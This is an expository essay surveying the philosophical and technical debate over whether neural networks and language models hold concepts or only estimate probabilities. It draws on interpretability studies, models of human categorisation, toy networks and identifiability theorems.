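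Boge avoids the word "concept" because concepts are systematic and plastic. Systematic concepts can be recombined. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to represent the animal separately from the two roles. Plastic concepts can gain new connections, as when biology students who know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics" gradually link it to prions and diabetes. Boge doubts that training on a single objective can produce such concepts.

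Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates pictures of scenes. David Bau and colleagues had found units in it that matched trees, and when they switched these off, trees disappeared from the pictures, so the units played the causal role that a concept would. But other units produced greyish violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a person would never learn a meaningful connection between beds and violet smudges, so the network had probably learned correlations between patches of pixels.

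This shows that some units match no sensible concept. It counts against the tree units only if a concept's meaning depends on everything connected to it, which is a disputed view. Another difficulty is that the definition makes a proxy something that fails in at least one task. Freiesleben's child who can add only positive numbers also fails in some tasks, yet most people would credit her with an incomplete concept of addition. So Boge has to rely on the kind of mistake a network makes, not on the fact that it makes mistakes. He also allowed that it would be much easier to defend the claim that networks have real concepts once they took in several kinds of input, such as images and text, as many now do.

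Part of the disagreement comes from the word "represent". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) separates two senses. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal mechanism that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents its target if its features resemble, correspond to or denote aspects of that target, as a scale model's features resemble those of a bridge. Duede considers it trivial that networks have representations in the functional sense. He thinks a network also represents its target in the relational sense, but that nobody has good reason to believe its individual units do.

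Freiesleben writes that he means scientific representation, which would be the relational sense. But his two conditions concern when a part becomes active and what it does, so they are close to the functional sense. Unit *h* can therefore represent a cat's face functionally even if only network A as a whole represents anything relationally. This makes the strong reading, in the relational sense, compatible with finding concepts in the functional sense.

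### Four tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tests neural networks against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. Fodor held that concepts cause thoughts and behaviour, apply to things in the world, and combine to form thoughts and other concepts. For the experiments, Lovering and Pavlick made images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an edge (clean or fuzzy). They tested five image networks, three of which other researchers had already trained on large datasets.

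| Test | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The right visual features determine the label | About 98% correct |
| Types | A detector for "vertical", trained on some classes, works on classes it has not met | Around 75% correct after training on the fewest classes, better with more |
| Modularity | Removing layout information leaves shape and edge intact | Largely passed |
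| Causality | After that removal, the system confuses classes that differ only in layout | All five networks failed |

Grounding weakened when the networks could use colour as a shortcut. In one version of the training images, 99% of the examples in a class had the same colour. On test images where colour no longer matched the class, the three pretrained networks still labelled 75% correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

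The failure on causality looks like a real case of the idle unit. Simple detectors could read the layout from the network's activity, but the network could still use layout to tell the classes apart after the researchers removed the information those detectors used. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network may represent "dax" as a symbol separate from its component concepts, and base its label on that symbol. They also warn that the removal method may be at fault, because it deletes only information that a linear classifier can pick up. In that case the example resembles the duplicate units, with a second copy of the layout information in a form the method missed. Repeating the removal did not help, because it damaged all the concepts at once.

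### Standards for language models

Language models have revived the dispute. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the view that these models are mere autocomplete. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they argue that we can learn little from the training task about how the models perform it. A model that can tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge will predict some texts better, so training favours any internal distinction that makes this possible. They grant that models also memorise fragments and rely on shallow patterns. In the terms used here, they accept the weak reading and reject the strong one.

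Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The direction is sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge, becoming active for photographs of it and descriptions in many languages. It is also specific, reaching its highest values only when the bridge is present in the input. Beckmann and Queloz concede that this does not make it a representation, because any model that compresses text well will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. They therefore also require that the model use the direction to produce its answers. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the direction at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

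That intervention meets the "manipulating" part of Freiesleben's functional condition. But the model never reaches ten times the maximum by itself, so the result shows what the direction can cause and is weaker evidence of what it normally does.

Unlike Freiesleben, Beckmann and Queloz also require that it be possible to apply a concept wrongly. A state whose function is to represent the bridge errs when it becomes active for something else. They follow philosophers who hold that training gives internal states such functions, because it keeps the states that improve predictions. But this can leave a state's function unclear. Training kept the snow detector because it raised the probability of "wolf" for pictures of wolves, so one could say that its function is to detect snow and it works perfectly, or that its function is to detect wolves and it often errs.

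Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) also includes a condition about misrepresentation, and it makes representation relative to a task: whether a set of activations represents a property depends on the information it carries and its causal role in that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects both the condition and the relativity to a task. It argues that tying representation to one task makes explanations less general, and that misrepresentation does not always lead to failure, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success in a narrow domain.

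Other proposals concern beliefs, which are built from concepts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires, roughly, that the states be right where one expects the model to know the answer (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls for researchers to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, including belief, desire and subjective probability. By this standard, finding the bridge direction is only a start, because the direction can be active whether the model believes that the bridge is orange, doubts it or has no view.

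Behaviour alone is weaker evidence that a model has a concept than that a person does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a concept as a set of rules for classifying objects, such as the rules for what counts as a haiku. Somebody who defines a haiku correctly probably understands the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways and a few questions rule those out. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could answer the same questions correctly without having the concept.

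Unit *h* in network A gets a different verdict from each standard:

| Standard | Does unit *h* represent "cat face"? |
|---|---|
| Information alone (the loosest usage in Baker and colleagues) | Yes, because its activation depends on whether the picture shows one |
| Freiesleben | Yes, because it coactivates and the prediction depends on it |
| Räz | In part, because it connects ears and whiskers with cats, but not with animals, fur or paws |
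| Boge | It is at most a proxy, which does the concept's work in one task |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Yes, if training selected it for detecting cat faces |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Undecided, because the network is too small to show uniformity across subjects |

### Categorisation as density estimation

Research on human categorisation gives a reason to think that estimating probabilities may itself be a way of having concepts, although asking "probabilities or concepts?" assumes that it is not. Psychologists have long debated two accounts of how people categorise things. In a prototype model, a person compares a new thing with one typical member of each category, while in an exemplar model they compare it with every member they remember.

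Prototype and exemplar models both calculate the probability of choosing category *j* for a thing *x* by multiplying the similarity of *x* to *j* by a bias towards *j*, then dividing by the sum of these products over all categories. Bayes' rule for the probability that *x* belongs to *j* has the same form, with the probability density P(*x*|*j*) in place of similarity and the category's base rate P(*j*) in place of bias. P(*x*|*j*) is how common things like *x* are among members of *j*. *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) showed that both models amount to ways of estimating this density. A prototype model assumes that each category has a distribution of a known shape, such as a bell curve, and estimates where it lies. An exemplar model puts a small bump on every remembered instance and adds the bumps up, a standard technique called kernel density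 estimation.

Suppose a person has seen three cats with snouts of 2, 3 and 4 centimetres and three foxes with snouts of 6, 8 and 10 centimetres, and now sees an animal with a 5-centimetre snout. Let the similarity between two animals whose snouts differ by *d* centimetres be exp(−*d*²/2), with no bias towards cats or foxes.

| Model | Similarity to cats | Similarity to foxes | Probability of "cat" |
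|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar (all three of each) | 0.61 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.75 | 0.61 + 0.01 + 0.00 = 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Prototype (averages of 3 and 8 cm) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The two models give different answers about the animal, but each output is a conditional probability that follows from an estimated density. *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Griffiths, Canini and colleagues, 2007) places the two models at opposite ends of a range. Between them, a category consists of several clusters, each with its own prototype, and the data determine the number of clusters. The paper's model is meant to capture an experiment in which people seemed to move from prototypes early in training to exemplars later. *Connectionist Models of Categorization* (Rosseel, 1996) extended the statistical interpretation with a similar mixture of bell curves.

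If, in people, sorting things into cats and foxes amounts to estimating probabilities, then the premise that a network estimates probabilities cannot by itself show that it lacks concepts, because the same argument would show that people lack them too. Chalmers's list of attitudes supports the same conclusion, since a subjective probability of 0.9 that a picture shows a cat has a content as well as a number, and that content involves the concept *cat*.

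The parallel has limits. Griffiths and colleagues describe such models as accounts of the problem people solve, not of the mental processes they use to solve it. People and classifiers may also estimate different things. The human models estimate P(*x*|*j*), which describes what cats are typically like, while a classifier needs only P(Y|X). Network A gives the right probability for every picture but contains no estimate of how many cats have whiskers.

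Defenders of a richer notion of concepts also reply that people use concepts to combine ideas and draw inferences, not only to sort things. A person who has the concepts "grey" and "cat" immediately understands "grey cat", but separate probability estimates for grey and cat do not determine the probability of the combination. If 30% of the animals in a collection are cats and 20% are grey, grey cats could make up anywhere from none to 20% of the animals. A person who learns that an animal is a cat also expects it to be warm-blooded, but network A has no output for warm-bloodedness.

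A network whose estimates obey the laws of probability draws some inferences correctly. For example, if it gives a picture a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.98 for "grey", it must give at least 0.96 for "grey cat", because each label is wrong with a probability of only 0.02. Obeying these laws is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence. But training with a loss that scores each label separately does not guarantee that the network's estimates will obey them on pictures unlike its training data.

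A system that combines concepts can also use probabilities. In slides titled *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick describes a system that has seen only blue squares and red circles and then mistakes a blue circle for a red one. The system may still represent colour and shape separately but give too much weight to how often circles were red. Conversely, a system can label new combinations correctly without building them from parts. She concludes that success on new combinations is neither necessary nor sufficient for having concepts that combine.

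*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) provides the best behavioural evidence. In its four experiments, language models learned logical concepts, combined them into rules and revised the rules as evidence came in. The models matched human learning more closely than symbolic programs with built-in logical concepts did. This is strong evidence that networks can do what combinable concepts enable people to do. To show that the models do it by combining concepts, researchers would also have to find the representations of the individual concepts, change them, and see the combined answers change accordingly.

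## The argument that only the whole network represents anything

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a network represents something only as a whole. This implies that a researcher who finds a concept inside a network has learned something about the network, but not about the world it makes predictions about.

### Elementwise and holistic representation

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model *elementwise representational* if every one of its elements represents an element of the phenomenon. Variables represent the phenomenon's components, mathematical relations represent dependencies between them, and parameters represent properties of those dependencies, such as their strength. Their example is Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon as two point masses. It has variables for the two bodies, a relation for how gravitational attraction accelerates them, and parameters for the masses and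 the gravitational constant.

Because each part of the model means something, physicists can calculate with the model and apply the results to the world. Given the Earth's mass, the gravitational constant and a distance of 384,000 kilometres, the model predicts that the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 2.7 millimetres per second squared. Doubling the Earth's mass in the model doubles this figure, so a physicist can conclude that a planet twice as heavy would pull on the Moon twice as hard from the same distance.

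Scientists build such models by choosing a few variables, allowing only simple relations, and interpreting or removing any part that turns out to mean nothing. Few models meet the definition completely. The noise term in a statistical model, for instance, only stands in for whatever the model leaves unexplained.

A model is *holistically representational* if only the model as a whole represents aspects of the phenomenon. The idea goes back to what the economist James Heckman calls Marschak's Maxim, that one can describe an aspect of the data's distribution directly, without first identifying its components. Deep neural networks are at the holistic end of a continuum, Newton's model is at the other end, and statistical models with many interaction terms are somewhere in between.

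The grades example shows what scientists gain and lose by moving along this continuum. The data cover Portuguese school students, with their grades in maths and Portuguese and 30 other characteristics, such as age and parents' education. The researchers first fit a linear model with one input:

maths grade = 0.80 + 0.77 × Portuguese grade

The slope of 0.77 means that students with one more point in Portuguese have on average 0.77 more points in maths. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91, so the researchers can conclude that the two skills are clearly associated. But the model predicts poorly, with an average squared error of 16.0 on held-back students, or a typical error of about 4 points.

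They then train a three-layer neural network on all the characteristics, and the squared error falls to 8.9, a typical error of about 3 points. Roughly half of the improvement comes from the extra inputs, since the earlier linear model, which also used several inputs, had an error of 12.4. The network has about 2,000 weights and constants, and none of them corresponds to anything about students. Raising one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

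The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for every accurate holistic model, there is an elementwise model that performs about as well. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that scientists should prefer the elementwise model if they have one, but doubt that they can usually find it. They also warn that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to the world, even if its parts are easy to interpret.

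### The argument, premise by premise

Some researchers hope that a network's parts will turn out to have counterparts in the world after all, once somebody examines them closely enough. The case against this hope has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training does not enforce elementwise representation.
2. Some common training techniques, such as dropout, discourage it.
3. The links that researchers have observed between units and human concepts are weak.
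4. Optimal prediction fixes only the function from inputs to outputs, which reflects P(Y|X).
5. Therefore a trained network represents aspects of P(Y|X), and only as a whole.

The loss does not reward a network for having meaningful parts. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much a network's hidden activity can vary while the loss stays at its minimum. It studies linear networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), which are simple enough to describe every setting of the weights that minimises the loss. In one task, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers could choose weights that keep the outputs optimal but make the items' hidden activity, drawn as points, form the shape of an elephant.

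This freedom shrinks if training also favours small weights, as it often does. The optimal networks with the smallest weights all have the same similarities between the items' hidden activity, and these reflect the inputs and the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues prove that a network needs such similarities for its predictions to survive small random changes to its weights. It can do well on new data without them.

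Even in the linear networks with the smallest weights, one can rotate the hidden activity without changing any output, so the activation of each single unit is arbitrary. This supports the premise about single units. But the pattern across the hidden layer reflects the task in every such network, and a layer is only part of the network, which counts against the conclusion. Most real networks allow fewer such changes than linear ones, because they apply a function such as max(0, ·) to each unit separately, and a rotation would usually change the output.

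**Dropout** switches off a random selection of units at each step of training, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. If each unit is off half the time, a concept carried by one unit is missing in half of the steps, but a concept carried by four units, any one of which is enough, is missing in only one step in sixteen. Dropout therefore favours networks that store a concept in several places. This is no reason to expect that the individual units represent nothing, since all four could respond to cat faces and only to cat faces. Freiesleben also cites findings that dropout makes units less selective, meaning that their activation differs less from class to class, without making the predictions worse. These findings support the premise better, though a unit could track a concept that several classes share.

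Units often respond to several unrelated things, several units often respond to the same thing, and removing a unit often changes the predictions less than one would expect. Even if this is true of most units, it doesn't follow that only the whole network represents anything, because a group of units could represent a concept that none of them represents alone. In network B, the units *u* and *v* together represent the cat face in this way.

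By definition, a model is elementwise representational only if *all* its elements represent something, so a single meaningless weight disqualifies it even if its other elements represent something. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that in some models only some elements represent something. They describe some that scientists build on purpose, such as a causal graph with meaningful arrows in which a flexible network estimates the strength of each arrow. To show that no element of an ordinary network represents anything, they need the evidence about units as well as the definition.

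Minimizing the loss singles out one input-output function, at least for inputs that can occur. To conclude that only the whole network represents anything, one must also assume that a model represents nothing beyond what optimal prediction determines. Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon is a counterexample. If we double the gravitational constant and halve both masses, the model predicts exactly the same orbits, so even perfect predictions of the orbits can't determine the three values separately. Physicists still take one of the mass parameters to represent the Earth's mass, because they have other evidence, such as laboratory measurements of the attraction between known masses.

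A defender can reply that physicists put the mass parameter into the model to represent mass, whereas nobody puts a unit into a network to represent cat faces. This difference matters if a part can get its meaning only from the person who builds the model. But if training can also supply meaning, as some philosophers in the previous section hold, evidence from inside the network could show what a unit represents, much as laboratory measurements do for mass.

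The assumption is more reasonable for the narrower question that Freiesleben and colleagues ask, which is what scientists can infer about the world. Statistical theory connects the network's predictions with P(Y|X) but provides no such connection for any single unit.

### Two networks for "exactly one"

A very small task shows how little good predictions reveal about concepts inside a network. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has to output 1 if exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. The following two networks both do this perfectly:

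- **Network C** has the units *p* = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and *q* = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is *p* − 2*q*.
- **Network D** has the units *r* = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and *s* = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its output is *r* + *s*.

| Input | *p* (C) | *q* (C) | *r* (D) | *s* (D) | Output of C and of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only x₁ on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only x₂ on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
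| both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network C, unit *q* is active when both inputs are on and inactive otherwise. Without it, the output when both are on would be 2 instead of 0. Unit *q* therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing the concept "both on", coactivation and functional role.

Network D's two hidden units have the same activations for "both on" as for "both off", so nobody could distinguish these inputs by examining single units, combinations of units or the whole layer. But its hidden activations differ between "only x₁" and "only x₂", while network C's do not. Each network's hidden layer preserves a distinction that the other's loses, and the networks cannot be told apart by their outputs.

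As with networks A and B, the weak reading is true of both C and D, and we cannot tell from their shared outputs whether the strong reading is true of C, that is, whether *q* represents "both on". Network D also solves the task without the concept "both on", so a network does not need that concept to solve it.

Gradient descent from random starting weights finds different solutions to this task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden units and got six distinct solutions, which fall into two families. They measured how similar the hidden activity was for each pair of inputs, and these similarities were almost uncorrelated between the two families.

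The two families compute different functions outside the task's four inputs, and so do networks C and D. If both inputs are 0.5, C outputs 1 and D outputs 0. The internal difference might therefore be only a difference in behaviour that does not show up in the data.

A change to network D removes this suspicion. Suppose we add two identical units, both computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and connect one to the output with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the network computes the same function as before, but its hidden layer now distinguishes "both on" from "both off". Removing either new unit alone makes the output wrong for "both on", so each has a functional role according to a test that removes one unit at a time, but removing both leaves every output unchanged.

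Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the function work by adding, duplicating or rescaling features in this way. They also prove that some features survive all these changes. In every such variant of network D, at least one unit has its threshold on the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has its fold. The complete function therefore determines which features this kind of network must have, but not which others it has. Training data determine less, because they fix the function only for inputs like those in the data.

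A system can also do the task without features, by storing the four answers in a table. *Representation in large language models* points out that a look-up table can reproduce any finite function that a system computes by processing representations. Behaviour also doesn't show whether the parts of a system work together. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems of four units each, in which the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.58 whatever state the system starts in. In the first, every unit reads the other three, while in the second, each unit after the first copies the one before it. A measure of how integrated a system is gives 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the second.

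Looking inside a network helps, but it does not always produce a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same "exactly one" task and tested every possible explanation of a certain kind. They found 85 subnetworks that solve the task on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a chain of logic gates, such as "and" and "or". The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a problem, since an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network without being the only one. But anyone who says that a unit computes "and" has to show why this description is better than the others that fit.

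### One skull, two networks

Larger networks can also produce the same outputs but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The researchers can therefore also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture, which shows how the unit responds to every input.

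The original skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program made new ones by changing the networks that had generated them. For the comparison, the researchers gave a network with the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The resulting picture looks the same as the original.

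In the bred network, the picture is left-right symmetric from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show disorganised patches, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a unified factored representation. They call the trained network's a fractured entangled representation, because it splits what should be one thing into several pieces and mixes things that should be separate.

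To test the objection that the trained network might have the same orderly features in combinations of units, the researchers looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still produced meaningful variations of a skull.

This is the counterpart of networks C and D. A network trained in the ordinary way reproduced the picture without anything like a mouth unit, as one would expect if training guarantees only the outputs. But the bred network has parts that correspond to a mouth and control it, so not all neural networks represent things only as wholes.

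The result concerns small networks that each draw one picture, and the researchers do not claim that gradient descent always produces disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

For language models, the evidence in Kumar and colleagues' paper is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts, but failed all three attempts with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it did not use the same mechanism for both sums. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but this does not show that the mechanisms had merged, because a model can also stop making mistakes by learning enough separate tricks.

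The difference between two such networks can matter even if their outputs are the same. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand that computes the absolute value of a number as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is how network D computes the difference between its inputs. They compared it with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. Then they trained all the networks further on only positive numbers, making the function less steep and then steep again 20 times.

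The trained networks gradually forgot the right answers for negative numbers, while the hand-built one mostly kept them. The hand-built network computes the absolute value once and then scales it, so a change in the scale affects positive and negative numbers equally. It lost this advantage and forgot more than the others when the researchers trained the networks towards a saw-tooth pattern, which lacks this symmetry. The bred skull network also forgot less than trained ones, except when the new task was to paint an X on one side of the skull.

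This is a difficulty for the strong reading. If a network were nothing more than its conditional probabilities, two networks with the same probabilities should respond in the same way to the same further training. The arrangement of weights in the hand-built network follows a real regularity in the task and determines how the network responds to further training, which is a reason to call it a representation of symmetry and not merely a convenient arrangement. Freiesleben's functional condition would leave this out, since it covers only what a part contributes to the network's predictions, not to its learning.

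### The training goal and the mechanism

The claim that language models are "just next token predictors" raises the same issue. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build the models by training them to predict the next token, but give two reasons why this description is incomplete.

One reason is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the manufacturer has not redesigned it for that purpose. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This argument works for finished chatbots, but not for a base model or an image classifier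 that has only ever had one objective.

Their other reason does apply to a base model. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice both predict the next token, so this description does not explain why the first can answer a question about who pitched well in the 1970s but not one about how to whisk an egg. They compare the description with the idea in biology that natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that they also had to describe how genes work together in genomes and organisms. Similarly, a language model assembles its text token by token using a learned network of relations between tokens, and explaining what the model can do requires describing these relations.

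A defender of the probability view has a good answer to the baseball example. The two models estimate different conditional distributions, one for text about baseball and one for text about baking, and this is enough to explain what each of them knows. It does not explain how either model computes its estimates, since networks C and D estimate the same distribution in different ways. So the training goal explains why a network makes the predictions it does, but the mechanism needs a separate account. That account may or may not mention concepts, and the relations between tokens that Grzankowski and his co-authors describe could be statistical.

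### Questioning the whole model

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that scientists can still learn from neural networks by analyzing the whole model rather than its parts, using what they call property descriptors. A property descriptor is a procedure that takes a trained model, together with knowledge about the inputs, and computes a property of the phenomenon. In Newton's model, a scientist can read such a property off a parameter, but with a neural network she calculates it from the model's predictions.

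There are four steps:

1. She states her scientific question as a statistical quantity.
2. She shows that one could calculate this quantity from the optimal predictor.
3. She estimates it from the actual network and finite data.
4. She works out how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose she asks what maths grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade. In symbols, this is E[Y | Xₚ], the average of the maths grade Y among students whose Portuguese grade is Xₚ. The network does not give this answer directly, because it uses all the characteristics X and not just the Portuguese grade. It was trained on squared error, so the optimal version of it, *m*, outputs the average maths grade for each full set of characteristics, E[Y | X]. The average for a large group is the average of the averages of its subgroups, weighted by their size, so:

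E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xₚ ] = E[ *m*(X) | Xₚ ]

She averages the network's predictions for all students with a given Portuguese grade. Statisticians call the resulting curve a conditional partial dependence plot.

Suppose, for example, that for students with 18 points in Portuguese, the network predicts a maths grade of 16 if they study a lot and 11 if they do not. If 90% of these students study a lot, the network's average prediction for them is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 11 = 15.5. A common alternative method uses the share of students in the whole school who study a lot, say 40%, and gives 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 11 = 13.0. This is what the network would predict on average if someone changed every student's Portuguese grade to 18 and nothing else. The figure correctly describes the network, but students who really have 18 points in Portuguese do not average 13.0 in maths.

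The researchers call the two aims scientific inference and model audit, and they blame much of the confusion about interpretation methods on mixing them up. A scientist uses the model only as a source of information about the world. An auditor wants to know about the model itself, for instance to find errors in it or to check that it obeys the law, and may have good reason to examine single units or to test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The researchers' scepticism about single units therefore need not worry an auditor, who wants to know what a unit does in the network whether or not it has a counterpart in the world.

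When the researchers apply the method to the real network, they find that maths grades rise with Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17 points, which the linear model could not show with its single slope of 0.77. Few students have grades outside this range, and the confidence intervals there are so wide that the true curve could look quite different. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network not being optimal, and less from the limited number of students they average over. A property descriptor has to be continuous, which means that a small error in the network causes only a small error in the answer.

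A related method, conditional feature importance, tests whether the Portuguese grade adds anything to the other characteristics. The researchers replace each student's Portuguese grade with a random value that fits the student's other characteristics, and measure the change in prediction error. The error increases, and the 90% confidence interval for the increase excludes zero, so the Portuguese grade carries information about maths that the rest of the data do not.

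The researchers admit that using a network to estimate the curve is often unnecessary. One could estimate it directly by averaging the real maths grades of the students who got each Portuguese grade, and early comparisons suggest that more direct statistical methods may be better for standard tasks. Property descriptors make most sense when a scientist has access to a powerful model but not to the data behind it, or has already trained a network for prediction and wants to learn more from it with little extra effort.

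Images are harder, because the questions people ask about them use concepts and the network's inputs are pixels. To find out how probable a cat is when a picture shows whiskers, a researcher has to specify which arrays of pixels show whiskers. In practice, people label pictures, and the researcher averages the network's outputs over the pictures with whiskers. Suppose there are 300 of these in the collection of cat pictures described earlier, 200 with pointed ears and 100 without. Network A would give an average of (200 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 300, or about 0.63, and so would network B, because the average depends only on the outputs. The concept of whiskers comes from the people who label the pictures, and the method works whether or not the network has that concept. Freiesleben and colleagues consider translating between pixels and concepts one of the most pressing problems in their field.

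## Whether accurate prediction requires concepts, and whose

The right prediction can depend on what kind of thing the input shows. A network may then have to tell the kinds apart to predict well, even if no label names them. How the kinds affect the labels determines whether this is necessary.

### Reading a hidden class off a prediction

Suppose a photo website trains a network to predict whether users will tag a picture "nature". Every picture shows either a bird or a plane, but no label gives this away. Users put the tag on 90% of the birds and 20% of the planes, and nothing else about a picture affects their choice. If *p* is the probability that a blurred picture shows a bird, the optimal output is

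0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

An output of 0.55 is therefore right only if *p* is 0.5. Anyone who knows the two rates can convert an output into the probability of a bird by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.7, as one converts Fahrenheit into Celsius. The same number estimates both the probability of a tag and the probability of a bird, so it makes little sense here to ask which of the two the network estimates.

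If the pictures also include hot-air balloons, which users tag "nature" 55% of the time, an output of 0.55 could come from a picture that is equally likely to show a bird or a plane, a clear picture of a balloon, or a picture that might show any of the three. A network can predict the tag as well as possible without distinguishing these cases.

Another tag, "festival", removes the ambiguity. Users put it on 10% of the birds, 10% of the planes and 80% of the balloons, so the optimal output for it is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of a balloon.

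| Output for "nature" | Output for "festival" | Probability of bird | Probability of plane | Probability of balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This works because the three classes form a triangle when each is plotted by its rates for the two tags, with birds at (0.9, 0.1), planes at (0.2, 0.1) and balloons at (0.55, 0.8). Every optimal pair of outputs is an average of the corners, weighted by the class probabilities, and only one set of weights gives each point in the triangle. With the "nature" tag alone, the classes lie on a line with balloons halfway between birds and planes, so different weights can give the same point.

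The general condition for recovering the class probabilities from the output is that no class's list of rates is a weighted sum of the other classes' lists. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the relation between the two as output = *ηM*, where *η* is the list of class probabilities and *M* is a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each possible answer. They stress that *η* cannot always be recovered from the output. Recovering it takes at least as many possible answers as classes, so a single yes-or-no tag is enough for two classes at most.

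Real networks only approximate P(Y|X), so a concept can be hard to recover from their outputs even when the condition holds. If users put the "festival" tag on 12% of balloons instead of 80%, one could still recover the probability of a balloon from a perfect output, but an error of 0.01 in the output would shift the recovered probability by 0.5.

The outputs also don't determine which classes are the right ones. Suppose the pictures of birds and planes were instead divided into "photogenic" ones, which users always tag "nature", and "dull" ones, which they tag "nature" 10% of the time. If a clear bird is 89% likely to be photogenic and a clear plane 11%, every output is the same as before. An accurate network therefore encodes the probability of a bird if birds and planes are the right classes, but its accuracy is not evidence that they are.

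### What equal predictions settle inside a network

The classes in this example show up in the output. Several theorems extend the reasoning one step further back, to the last hidden layer.

Most classifiers and language models turn this layer's activations into probabilities in the same way. The activations are a list of *d* numbers, *f*(*x*), and each possible answer *y* has its own list of *d* weights, *g*(*y*). To score each answer, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score.

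Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, their last layers are the same up to a linear transformation. That is, one fixed matrix *A* turns the activations of one network into those of the other for every input. The proof is short:

1. Divide the probability of answer *y*₁ by that of answer *y*₀ and take the logarithm. The result is the difference between their scores, *f*(*x*) multiplied by *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀).
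2. This is one linear equation for the *d* unknown numbers in *f*(*x*). With *d* + 1 possible answers there are *d* such equations, and if they are independent they determine *f*(*x*).
3. The other network has the same probabilities, so its activations solve equations with the same left-hand sides and different fixed weights. Combining the two sets of equations gives *A*.

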